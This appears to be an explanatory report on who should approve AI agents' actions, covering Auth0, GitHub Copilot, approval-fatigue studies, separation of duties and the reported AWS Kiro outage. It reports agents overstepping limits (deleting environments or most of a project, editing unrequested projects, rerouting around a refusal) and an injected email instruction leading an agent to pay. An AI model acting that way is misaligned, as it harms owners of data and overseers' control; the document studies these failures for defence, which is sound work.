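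Auth0 distinguishes the *initiating user*, who starts the process, from the *authorising user*, who approves it. They can be the same person, as when a shopper at a self-service kiosk confirms a payment on their phone, or different people, as when a supervisor approves the cancellation of an employee's order.

However, approval may not be independent even when the initiator and approver are different users. In Auth0, the initiator can also be an AI agent. If a sales employee's agent starts the process and the employee approves it, Auth0 would treat them as two parties, even though the employee would be approving their own request.

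Auth0's main example is a transfer of $2,500. The agent's software looks up the authorising user's ID and sends it to Auth0 with a message of up to 64 characters. The software can also add structured details, such as the amount, the two accounts, and the recipient's name. Auth0 returns a reference number, which the software uses to check for a decision every five seconds.

Auth0 sends a notification to the authorising user's registered phone. An app on the phone retrieves the transfer details from Auth0 and displays them, and the user accepts or declines. If the user accepts, the agent's software receives an access token, a digital pass that it can present to the payment system. The token includes the approved details. Auth0 asks for a new decision each time, even if the same person has approved a similar transfer before.

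The structured details are optional, but without them the approver has little to base a decision on. A 64-character message has room to mention 1,200 merges, but not to identify the records.

The details in the token protect the transfer only if the payment system reads them. Auth0 checks that the payment system accepts that type of request, but leaves the amount and recipient for the payment system to check. If the payment system checked only that the token was valid, the agent could use an approval for $2,500 to send $25,000. In Auth0's sample response, the token stays valid for 24 hours, so the payment system also has to prevent the agent from using it for a second transfer.

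Auth0 sends approval requests as phone notifications by default, and a company has to enable email. Auth0 considers email less secure because it is more exposed to phishing, in which an attacker imitates a genuine message.

CIBA requires the developer to supply the authorising user's ID, which could come from a directory lookup or be a fixed setting. An Auth0 (2025) tutorial uses a fixed setting for an agent at an imaginary zoo. Any employee can report an emergency, but only one coordinator has permission to start the emergency protocol, so the developer writes that coordinator's ID into the agent's settings. When the coordinator accepts a request, the agent receives a token for the coordinator's permission and uses it to start the protocol.

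The arrangement uses the coordinator's authority properly, since the employee who raised the alarm never gains the permission. However, the tutorial describes a notification that details the emergency, while its code always sends the same message, "Emergency protocol triggered". In the tutorial's example, the coordinator would have to find out some other way that an animal called Alex has escaped. The settings also name no deputy, so the protocol can't start through the agent when the coordinator is unreachable.

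### Running, refusing or running out of time

After the last approval, Frontegg automatically resumes the original tool call. A rejection at any step blocks the call. In GitLab, a refused agent may stop or try another approach. An agent that couldn't merge the customer records might propose deleting the duplicates one at a time, and the approver would then have to recognise that the new request has the same effect.

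Products also differ in how long they wait and what they do if nobody answers. Creatio gives a user who is chatting with the agent five minutes by default and a designated approver an hour. If nobody answers in time, the action doesn't run. In August 2026, Creatio's documentation still described passing a user's unanswered request to a designated approver. Auth0 allows at most five minutes, and the agent gets the same error whether the approver refuses or doesn't answer.

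Frontegg can instead approve an action automatically when time runs out. This setting is off by default in at least one product version, and Frontegg recommends it only for low-risk actions, where it treats silence as consent. With a two-hour limit, the merge could go ahead because the database owner was in a long meeting. Nobody would have judged the action, and its only authorization would come from whoever chose the setting.

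The time limit also affects who can realistically approve a request. Five minutes may be enough for a requester who is already at the keyboard, but a manager or resource owner may need several hours to see the request and find out what the action would affect. Creatio's maximum for a designated approver is 24 hours, so a request sent on Friday evening would expire before the office opened on Monday.

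## How well can the requesting user judge the action?

Several of these products ask the requester simply because that person is already using the agent. A better reason is that requesters know what they wanted, so they can notice when an action has nothing to do with it. In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 67.3% of software practitioners were less likely to allow an action that didn't fit the task, and 63.6% checked unexpected requests more carefully. A manager or database owner would first have to find out what the task was.

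The requester is also the person waiting for the agent to finish. A salesperson who needs a clean customer list by noon will probably answer an approval request within minutes, while the same request might sit unread in a busy colleague's inbox. But waiting also gives the requester a reason to approve the action. One practitioner complained that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

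Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. Requesters can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas a request to act often shows a technical command. The two rates aren't a fair test of judgement, because most commands are harmless and users may reject a plan just to improve it. Still, they suggest that a company should ask the sales employee early in the process which customers the clean-up should cover, and not only ask for approval of a list of 1,200 record numbers at the end.

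### An experiment with 113 people

Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* studied US adults who didn't work in the software industry. After exclusions, 113 people each supervised the same simulated day, in which an AI assistant organized an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport, and finished the travel plans. The assigned task required 11 of the day's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond the task. For example, the assistant proposed to buy a $25 lounge pass, read the user's private messages, and permanently delete an old work timesheet.

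Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Every action:** 34 people approved or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automatic reviewer:** 44 people had an AI model that let eight actions through and passed the other ten to them. Those ten included all seven overreach actions.
- **Own rules:** 35 people began by setting four rules, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first, or never do it. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

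| Design | Overreach actions blocked | Overreach requests that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 59.6% | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| Automatic reviewer | 53.9% | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| Own rules | 39.6% | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

People who set their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjusting for the mix and order of the actions, Yan estimated that this design blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Yan added some late participants to the rules group alone, but the result was similar among the 94 people recruited before that.

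The rules did little because most postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 35 participants, 23 chose it even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group.

The approval rates in the last column come from an exploratory analysis, and the rate for the rules group isn't directly comparable with the others. People in that group saw a request only if they had chosen "ask first" for that kind of action, so the rate excludes those who had ruled it out. The experiment therefore can't show why the rate was so high.

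Even the lowest approval rate, 40.3%, is a poor result for a human check. A harmless phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone allowed, raises it somewhat. Without the call, the rates would be 32.4% for people asked to approve every action, 39.8% with the automatic reviewer, and 60.7% with rules. The automatic reviewer had flagged all of these actions.

Participants also approved some kinds of actions they had earlier said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, they answered questions about examples that matched some of the later actions. People in the rules group answered "never" to examples matching 56 of the overreach requests they later received, but approved 24 of those requests. They may have had good reasons to reconsider, but a company can't assume that a requester's earlier preference will hold once an agent makes a specific offer. Participants in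 all three designs felt highly in control, so asking requesters whether they feel in control would not reveal the problem.

Yan assigned the tasks, so the participants only stood in for real requesters. They hadn't planned the trip, and the money and messages weren't theirs. A real traveller might protect private messages more carefully, but might also want the $12 travel insurance that the experiment counted as overreach, since requesters are entitled to extend their own tasks. The approval rates therefore show how readily people accept a plausible extra, but are weaker evidence of how often requesters misjudge what they want.

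An employee who accepts an extra because it seems useful may be spending or deleting something that belongs to the employer. The lounge pass might go on a company card, and the deleted timesheet might be one that payroll needs.

### How attention fades

*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, studies real requesters approving actions in their own work. Larissa Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August about coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They then surveyed 115 practitioners to see whether the same patterns held more widely, and 107 answered the questions about permissions.

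Of those 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. On another question, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The true figures may be worse, since people were describing their own diligence. The researchers also recruited participants through personal contacts, online communities and social media, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views on agents.

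The interviews help explain what repeated approval meant. One person worried about permissions at first, but noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones and "stopped caring". Another often approved without much thought when rushing to finish something. A third, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, would read nothing and just test the result. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues advise against software that treats a long run of approvals as a considered preference. If a tool offered to stop asking after an employee had approved 50 merges, the employee could grant a standing permission out of tiredness.

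In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners checked more carefully when an action involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. But even a careful approval can allow more than the requester expects. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent also changed others.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention under repeated requests *approval fatigue*. The company later tried to measure it with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

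These testers were not risking their own projects, which may have made them careless, though they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was arguing for an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. It doesn't explain how it chose when each tester saw the dangerous command, so testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways. Still, the drop is large and consistent with approval fatigue.

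A high approval rate is much weaker evidence of inattention, because a careful approver will also approve nearly every request if nearly every request is safe. Anthropic cites users' 97% approval rate in Claude Code to suggest that many of them click reflexively, but OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of Codex's requests. To find out whether its employees are paying attention, a company needs to look at how they respond to unsafe requests.

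Requesters may not notice their own lapses until something goes wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom said they kept prompting and approving while caring only whether the final result worked. One started checking more carefully after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. In the researchers' coding experiment, participants readily caught visible failures but often missed hidden defects. A wrong customer merge would be more like a hidden defect, because the database would normally report that the merge had succeeded.

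Approvers get tired, so a developer choosing one also has to consider how many requests that person will receive. If the developer of the clean-up agent presented each of its 400 or more merges separately, the sales employee would probably stop paying much attention well before the end. A single request would avoid this, but the employee would have to judge 1,200 records at once. The developer could group the clear duplicates into one batch and ask separately about the few merges that need the employee's knowledge, such as the one between the hospital and its clinic.

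### When requesters switch the checks off

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without asking permission. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 come from GitHub, where developers report software problems. In 158 cases, someone suffered confirmed harm. The rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that could lead to harm.

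The researchers sorted the causes into failures of the AI model, failures of the software around it, and failures of user review. Many reports had more than one cause. User review contributed to 105 of the 290, for two reasons:

- In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval.
- In 31, the approval request told the user too little about what would happen.

Some reports fell into both groups. One uninformative request was for a routine-looking command that ran a setup script. Approving it allowed whatever code the script contained, none of which appeared in the request. Hossain and colleagues tried to address this problem with fuller approval screens, but these can't help people who never see them.

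In most of the 105 reports, the requester had stopped judging individual actions altogether, rather than misjudging a particular one, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. One user switched off delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In ordinary use, too, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, according to Anthropic. A company that relies on requesters as approvers therefore has to decide whether they may also change the approval settings.

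The reports can't show how often requesters approve harmful actions, because someone who refuses a bad command has little reason to write about it, so successful reviews are largely missing. Most of the cases also involve files on developers' own machines, where the requester often owns what the agent damages. In a shared customer database, the requester would be less likely to recognise the damage.

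Even on their own machines, requesters often recognised harm too late. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when they became aware of it. But 40% of the cases where recoverability could be determined involved permanent loss. Knowing what the files should have contained helped these users see the mistake, but they needed to see it before the agent acted.

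### When the agent has more rights than the requester

A requester who reads every approval request carefully may still lack the authority to approve the action. If the agent runs on an account with more permissions than the requester has, such as its builder's, the approval step can hide that lack of authority.

Computer scientists call the underlying problem a *confused deputy*: a program uses its own greater rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated source code into a form a computer could run, was allowed to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output.

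One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there, then let it overwrite the billing information. Checking the user's own rights would have prevented this. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from both its user and its own licence, but no way to indicate which it was using for which file.

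*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition for AI agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, each consisting of a person or agent and a resource they may access. An agent becomes a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent is allowed to open the human resources database, but the employee is not. If the agent answers, it uses its own access rights when it should be limited to the employee's.

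Asking the requester to approve can stop some unintended actions but not others. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the job to a second agent without mentioning that it was only supposed to read, and the payment system accepts the second agent's valid credentials. The requester would be a useful approver here because they know they asked for a summary and can refuse the payment if the approval request shows it clearly.

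In the salary example, approval by the requester adds nothing, because the employee who asked for the salaries would just confirm that they want them. Their answer is sincere and well informed, but it doesn't affect whether they are allowed to see the data.

The same gap can arise in a current product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains how employees can build agents for their colleagues. For each connected application, the builder chooses whether the agent uses the account of whoever runs it or a shared "agent-owned" account. By default, the agent asks for approval before taking an action that changes something. According to OpenAI's guidance for administrators, the builder decides which actions are available and when the agent asks its end users to approve them.

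Suppose a sales analyst builds the agent that cleans up customer records and connects it to the database through the analyst's own account. The merge could then proceed as follows:

1. The analyst shares the agent with the sales team.
2. A salesperson, whose own account can view duplicates but not merge them, asks the agent to clean them up.
3. The agent proposes the merge and asks the salesperson for approval.
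4. The salesperson checks the records, finds that they really are duplicates, and approves.
5. The database checks the analyst's account, which has the right to merge, and carries out the action.

No step checked whether the salesperson was allowed to merge records, although nobody acted dishonestly and every check worked as designed. The approval showed that the salesperson wanted the merge, and the database confirmed that the analyst's account could perform it. The salesperson might even have taken the approve button to mean they had permission. The database's history would probably name the analyst, who may not have known about the merge.

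OpenAI warns that people who use such an agent may be able to act through the builder's connections "as the creator". It recommends a service account, which belongs to no individual, with only the access the agent needs. The agent then doesn't use the analyst's personal access, but the gap remains if the service account can merge records.

The most direct remedy is to run the action on the requester's account, which administrators can require in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The database would then block the merge even if the salesperson had approved it. This remedy isn't available for agents that run on a schedule or for OpenAI's agents in Slack.

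Where an agent has to use a shared account, its builder can narrow what that account may do. In OpenAI's product, for example, a builder can restrict an email tool to recipients at one company. This reduces the damage but treats every user alike, so a merge tool that the sales manager needs would remain open to the salesperson. The software would also have to check the requester's own rights before accepting their approval. For the salary request, both the employee and the agent would need access to the database.

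Tymshare first tried something similar, a command that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the changes spread through the system. Hardy preferred a design based on *capabilities*, references that identify a resource and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would have no other authority to use for that output. An agent built this way would receive access to particular records along with the task, and a salesperson without merge rights could not pass them to the agent.

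Sometimes a company deliberately gives an agent more rights than its users have. An IT department might let employees unlock their own accounts through an agent that could unlock anyone's. That is safe if the department has authorised this use and the software restricts each employee to their own account. If finance had delegated merges of fewer than 50 records to sales, the salesperson's approval could be enough for a batch of 40, but someone else would have to approve the batch of 1,200.

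## What happens when requesters approve their own agents' actions?

A salesperson who approves a merge their own agent proposed confirms that they want it. For the batch of 1,200, the company also wants a second person to agree, and the salesperson can't be that person, however carefully they checked the list.

Requesters who approve their own agents' actions can confirm those actions, but they can't provide a second person's check. That requires an *independent approval*, from someone who neither requested nor prepared the action. The two kinds of approval are easy to confuse because the button looks the same and the log shows "approved" either way. Companies require independent approval under a rule called *separation of duties*, which prevents any one person from both starting and authorising a sensitive action. The rule makes fraud harder, since a thief would need an accomplice. It also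 helps with honest mistakes, because the second person may know something the first didn't.

### Is the agent a tool or a separate author?

One position is that an agent is just its user's tool. On this view, an employee who runs a spreadsheet macro that deletes 500 rows has deleted them, and the macro isn't a separate participant. If the company already lets the employee delete those rows, letting them approve an agent's deletion adds no risk. GitHub, whose site many companies use to store and review their code, takes roughly the same position on its coding agent, Copilot. Its guidance is that developers should use Copilot as a tool and are responsible for checking what it produces.

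The other position is that the agent is a separate author whose work the user reviews. An agent picks its own steps, and the user may first learn of them from the approval request. In Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, says that human operators know the overall environment and what they shouldn't do in it, while an AI will use whatever resources it can reach to achieve its goal. On this view, the salesperson didn't write the list of 1,200 records, so their approval is a real review of the agent's work and might seem to count as the second check.

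The first position is right about who is responsible but wrong that there is no new risk. People usually know what their macro will do, but with an agent they may approve something they would never have thought of doing, as many of Yan's participants did. The second position is right that the user has something to review, but the review isn't independent, because the salesperson chose the goal and is waiting for the result. If they didn't know when they wrote the instruction that billing relies on the old identification numbers, they probably still don't know when the agent asks for approval.

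Requesters' approval of their own agents' actions satisfies separation of duties if the company would let them do the same action alone, by hand. Otherwise, their approval isn't enough, whether the agent is considered a tool or an author. An account manager who may email customers without asking anyone can approve an email that an agent has drafted. A buyer who needs a second signature on a €12,000 order still needs it when an agent fills in the form.

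The question has to cover the whole job. A company may let a salesperson merge two records but not 1,200. It may also have no written limit on manual merges, because the work was too slow to need one. Merging 1,200 records by hand would take days or weeks, and a colleague would probably notice before the end. The company therefore has to ask what it would allow if the salesperson proposed the full batch today, which may be less than the salesperson's account allows.

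The answer sets the minimum amount of checking. A company can still require a second person's approval when an agent does a task that employees do alone, for example because the agent makes more mistakes or because requesters have stopped reading its approval requests. But it shouldn't require less checking just because an agent did the task.

### Why companies separate proposing from approving

The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, gave an influential explanation of why organisations divide up decisions in this way. They wanted to know how large corporations survive when the people who make the decisions bear little of the financial risk. They divided a decision into four steps, which also fit the merge of customer records:

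1. **Initiation:** someone proposes a way to use resources. The salesperson asks for a clean-up, and the agent turns the request into a list of merges.
2. **Ratification:** someone chooses which proposals will go ahead. This is the approver's step.
3. **Implementation:** someone carries out the decision. Here, software runs the merges.
4. **Monitoring:** someone measures how well the decision-makers did and rewards them accordingly. Finance might check whether the next invoices reach the right customers and report the result to the sales manager.

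Fama and Jensen group initiating and implementing a decision as *decision management*, because the same people usually do both, and ratifying and monitoring it as *decision control*. In the merge case, the agent does most of the decision management on the salesperson's behalf. If the salesperson also ratifies the merge, one person is responsible for three of the four steps.

Fama and Jensen argue that this is dangerous when the person managing a decision doesn't bear a major share of its financial consequences. Those consequences fall on the *residual claimants*, the people entitled to whatever is left after the organisation has made its promised payments. In a large company, they are the shareholders. A manager who risks other people's money is more likely to act against their interests, so the organisation gives control of the decision to someone else. In the merge case, the salesperson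 gets a clean list by noon, but if invoices go to the wrong addresses, finance has to repair the records and the company may lose money. Even an honest salesperson may give too little weight to a problem that another team will have to fix.

Fama and Jensen's definition of this separation requires only that no individual has exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision. An employee can therefore manage some decisions and control others. For example, this salesperson could approve a merge that a colleague's agent proposed, if sales had the authority to permit it.

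They also explain when separation is unnecessary. In some organisations, one or a few people hold most of the detailed knowledge needed for a decision, and passing it on would take a lot of time and effort. It is then efficient for those people to both manage and control decisions, provided they also bear most of the consequences. The simplest case is the owner of a one-person business. If the owner's agent proposes to delete some old price quotes, the owner knows which ones still matter and will suffer if the choice is wrong. A second approver would first have to learn what the owner already knows.

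An organisation's size is only a rough guide to whether it needs a second approver. Fama and Jensen point out that a small research university can have knowledge spread among many staff, while at an investment fund with enormous assets, only a few people may have the relevant knowledge. They also predict that a small firm will start to have different people propose and approve important decisions when outsiders invest in it, because other people then share the losses. Similarly, a salesperson's private contact list needs no second approver, but once billing starts to use it, a mistake affects people who had no say.

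This theory is about why certain kinds of organisation survive, and it doesn't measure how well approvals work. It doesn't necessarily call for a second person to approve almost everything, even though few employees own much of the company they work for. Fama and Jensen are concerned with important decisions, and they count the cost of controls as well as the losses that controls prevent. Companies let employees send most emails alone because checking each one would cost more than the occasional bad email. A company that asks what an employee may do alone by hand can reuse the balance between those costs that it has already found for human work.

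Monitoring can sometimes make up for weak ratification. If an agent changes the labels on customer records, the salesperson could approve the changes and a colleague could review them at the end of the week. That wouldn't work for the merge, because the original records would be gone by then.

### How GitHub counts approvals

Many software teams already apply separation of duties to code. On GitHub, a programmer proposes a change by opening a *pull request*, which colleagues can examine before someone merges it into the shared code. The team can require a certain number of approvals before a merge, and programmers can't approve their own pull requests.

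When a developer asks Copilot to do work, Copilot opens the pull request itself. Under the rule in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that developer's approval doesn't count toward the required approvals, so another reviewer has to approve the pull request.

Without this rule, a developer could get around the team's approval requirement by asking an agent to write the change. Suppose a team requires one approval. If Maya writes a change herself, a colleague has to approve it. If she asks Copilot for the same change and the bot counts as the only author, she can approve and merge the pull request without involving a second person. The table shows the minimum number of people involved in each case, assuming all approvers are human.

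| Approvals required | Maya writes the code | Copilot writes it and is the only author | Copilot writes it under GitHub's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 people | 1 person | 2 people |
| 2 | 3 people | 2 people | 3 people |

GitHub gives essentially this reason for its rule, saying that it maintains the controls a team expects when it requires approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains that administrators can also let an AI reviewer's approval count toward the required number. A team that wants a second person's check should therefore leave that option off or require one more approval.

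In 2025, when the agent was in public preview, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* told developers that they "won't be able to approve" a pull request they had started by assigning a task to Copilot. In the later wording, the developer can approve it, but the approval doesn't count.

The newer version handles the two kinds of approval better. Maya can record that the code does what she wanted, which helps the next reviewer, but her approval doesn't count toward the requirement. The newer version also applies to anyone who asks Copilot to create a pull request. The 2025 wording mentioned only assigning an *issue*, GitHub's name for a written task or problem report, so read literally, it didn't cover a developer who asked for the same work in a chat.

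GitHub's documentation isn't entirely consistent. Its page on the agent's risks still describes the requester as unable to approve, and so does *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, a training unit from GitHub's parent company, Microsoft. All the versions require another reviewer, but a requester's approval may appear on the page without having counted, which matters to anyone auditing a team's approvals.

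The rule depends on knowing who the requester was. GitHub records Copilot as the author of each saved change and the developer who requested it as a co-author. It has since started to treat the requester more like an author. In June 2026, searches for a developer's own pull requests began to include those Copilot had opened at the developer's direction, according to GitHub's *Copilot authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026). Automatically generated release notes now credit the developer as well as Copilot, according to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026).

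GitHub treats Copilot as a separate and less trusted author for a different approval on the same pull request. This approval controls *workflows*, automated jobs that many projects use to build and test new code and that may have access to passwords or other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that Copilot has the status of an outside contributor, so by default these jobs don't run on its code until a person approves them. Anyone with permission to change the project's code can approve them, including the requester, and an administrator can remove the step.

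Maya's click can therefore start the tests, but it doesn't meet the requirement for merging. That is reasonable if she could start the same tests alone by submitting her own code, as developers with this permission usually can.

GitHub's description of the rule excludes only the person who asked for the pull request, so it is unclear how the rule treats someone who changes it later. A colleague with the right permission can tell Copilot to change an existing pull request, or can edit the code directly. If Ben tells the agent to rewrite half of Maya's change and then approves the result, he is partly approving his own request. A team that wants independent review would need someone else to review Ben's half.

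### What happened at Amazon

In December 2025, a service at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), failed in an incident involving Kiro, the company's own coding agent. The *Financial Times* reported on it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. They described a 13-hour interruption and said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

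The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the newspaper said the engineers didn't need a second person's approval before making changes, although such changes normally require it.

Amazon has confirmed less than this. It acknowledged a disruption to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed user error, specifically a role with the wrong access rights, and argued that the same thing "could occur with any developer tool" or with manual work. It also announced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement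 that Kiro had deleted anything.

The *Financial Times* also described a second outage. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

Amazon said in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action, and that users configure which actions it can take. That request goes to the engineer using the agent, so the engineer approves their own agent's action. Amazon's statement doesn't establish whether the engineer saw such a request in December, but even a carefully considered approval from that engineer would not have been a check by a second person.

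If the newspaper's account is right, AWS only partly treated Kiro as the engineer's tool. It gave Kiro the engineer's permissions but didn't require the second approval that normally went with them. If Amazon's account is right, an engineer with the same faulty role could have caused the outage by hand. Either way, requiring a second person to approve the change first would have been a sensible precaution, though nobody can know whether that person would have spotted the problem. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not", nobody should have that much access to production without peer review.

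Amazon's new requirement is hard to assess from outside. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* notes that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers an agent's access. The requirement is also to review access, which may differ from reviewing each action. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for an afternoon, the engineer's agent might make dozens of changes that the colleague never sees.

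A second dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site. In *Proceed with caution*, Rogelberg (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to make junior and mid-level engineers get sign-off from more senior engineers on AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that it has no such requirement. It also said publicly that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

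Other reports suggest that Amazon did plan some extra checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing documents seen by *Business Insider*, puts the number of affected systems at about 335. These reports don't necessarily contradict the denial, because a company can add checks to its most important systems without singling out AI. But they don't establish that Amazon ever required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

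Unlike GitHub's rule, which excludes the requester regardless of rank, the reported plan would have covered only junior and mid-level engineers. It would have made up for their inexperience, but a senior engineer could presumably still have approved their own agent's changes.

According to Amazon's statement, only one of the March outages involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Requiring approval for agents' actions could not have prevented it, because the engineer made the mistake and the agent only gave advice. Requiring a second person on risky changes, whoever or whatever makes them, would have covered both this incident and the one in December.

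### Who must not approve

"Someone else must approve" is too vague for software to enforce, because it doesn't settle who counts as the first person. When an action needs independent approval, a person should be able to approve it only if they have the authority to permit it and neither of the following is true:

- They gave an instruction that led to the action. The instruction may have gone to this agent or another one, or they may have set up a schedule or trigger.
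- They chose or changed any of the action's details, either by hand or through an agent working on their instructions.

In symbols, let A be the set of people with the authority to permit the action, R the people whose instructions led to it, and P the people who prepared or changed it. The eligible approvers are

A \ (R ∪ P),

which means everyone in A who is in neither R nor P. If nobody is left, the action has to wait until the company gives someone else the authority. The software shouldn't fall back on the requester.

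The sets contain people, so an administrator with two accounts counts once. An agent can't be an eligible approver. If a manager's agent answers a request on the manager's behalf, the software shouldn't treat the answer as coming from a second person.

The rule also has to identify the person who made the request, even if they made it for someone else. Microsoft's *Request access package on-behalf-of other identities* describes how a manager can request access rights for an employee and then approve the request. If the software recorded only the employee as the requester, the manager's approval would look independent. An agent's owner or sponsor can also request access rights for the agent, and the rule would bar whichever of them made the request from approving it.

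Preventing an agent from approving its own actions doesn't stop the requester from approving them. In *OpenPort Protocol*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a standard way for agents to use business software. By default, when an agent tries to change something, it creates only a draft, which a person approves through a separate administration system. They call that system a natural place to enforce separation of duties. The agent can't approve its own draft there, but a requester with an administrator's login could, unless the system also checks that the approver isn't the requester.

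#### Agents that run on a schedule

When an agent runs overnight without a new request, the requester is whoever set up the schedule or wrote the instructions it follows. An analyst who set up a weekly clean-up in March is still the requester in November, even if they have forgotten about it. If a colleague takes over the schedule, the colleague becomes a requester for later runs. The analyst remains excluded from approving the agent's actions as long as it uses the analyst's instructions.

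Companies can easily let requesters approve their own agents' actions by mistake, because the person who set up an agent is often the obvious person to ask about it. For example, Microsoft's computer-use agents may send review requests to the person who built the tool. If that person also scheduled the task, they are approving their own request.

Some agents start automatically when an event occurs, such as someone submitting a form. The person who set up the trigger then counts as a requester, and so does an employee who submits the form to get something done. Otherwise, a salesperson could submit a form asking for a merge and then approve the merge, arguing that the agent had started by itself.

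#### Agents that other agents start

A sales employee's agent might pass the merge to a second agent that specialises in databases. The employee is still the requester, even though the second agent got its instruction from software. The software therefore has to pass along the employee's identity and any limits the employee set with the task. If the identity is lost, nobody can show that an approver is independent, and the safest course is to hold the action until someone has traced the request.

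The database agent may have its own owner, such as Tom, who runs the database. If the agent only carries out merges that others specified, Tom neither requested nor prepared them, so he can approve them. If the agent chose which records to merge using instructions Tom wrote, he helped prepare the action, so someone else should check it.

GitHub keeps records that allow such tracing. For each change Copilot makes, it names the requester as co-author and links to the log of the agent's work, so a reviewer can see how the change came about.

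#### Settings that skip the approval

Many products let someone turn off approval requests or approve a whole category of actions in advance. If a requester is allowed to do the action alone by hand, they can skip the approval without breaking separation of duties. But they also lose the chance to catch the agent's mistakes, which may still be a good reason for the company to forbid skipping it.

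If an action needs independent approval, turning off the approval step amounts to approving every future action in advance. A requester who can't approve one merge of 1,200 records shouldn't be able to approve every such merge by changing a setting. Changing the setting therefore needs independent approval too. Otherwise, a developer who is also an administrator could lower the number of required approvals to zero, merge the agent's code, and restore the old number.

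The same applies to written policies if an agent consults them to decide when to ask for approval. Suppose the policy exempts merges of fewer than 50 records and the salesperson can edit it. The salesperson could change 50 to 5,000 and remove the second person from those merges without touching any approval setting. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for managing the documents that agents rely on. The system records who authorised each version for use by AI and includes a separation-of-duties rule for those authorisations. It leaves the approval of agents' actions to other software, so a company would need both kinds of control.

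A very small team may have nobody who can give the one independent approval required for Copilot's work, for example if the company has only one programmer. The programmer could approve the work from a second account, but that would record a check that never happened. It would be better to pay an outside reviewer or openly drop the requirement. Dropping it makes sense if the programmer owns the business and would bear most of the losses from a mistake, but much less sense if the code handles other people's money.

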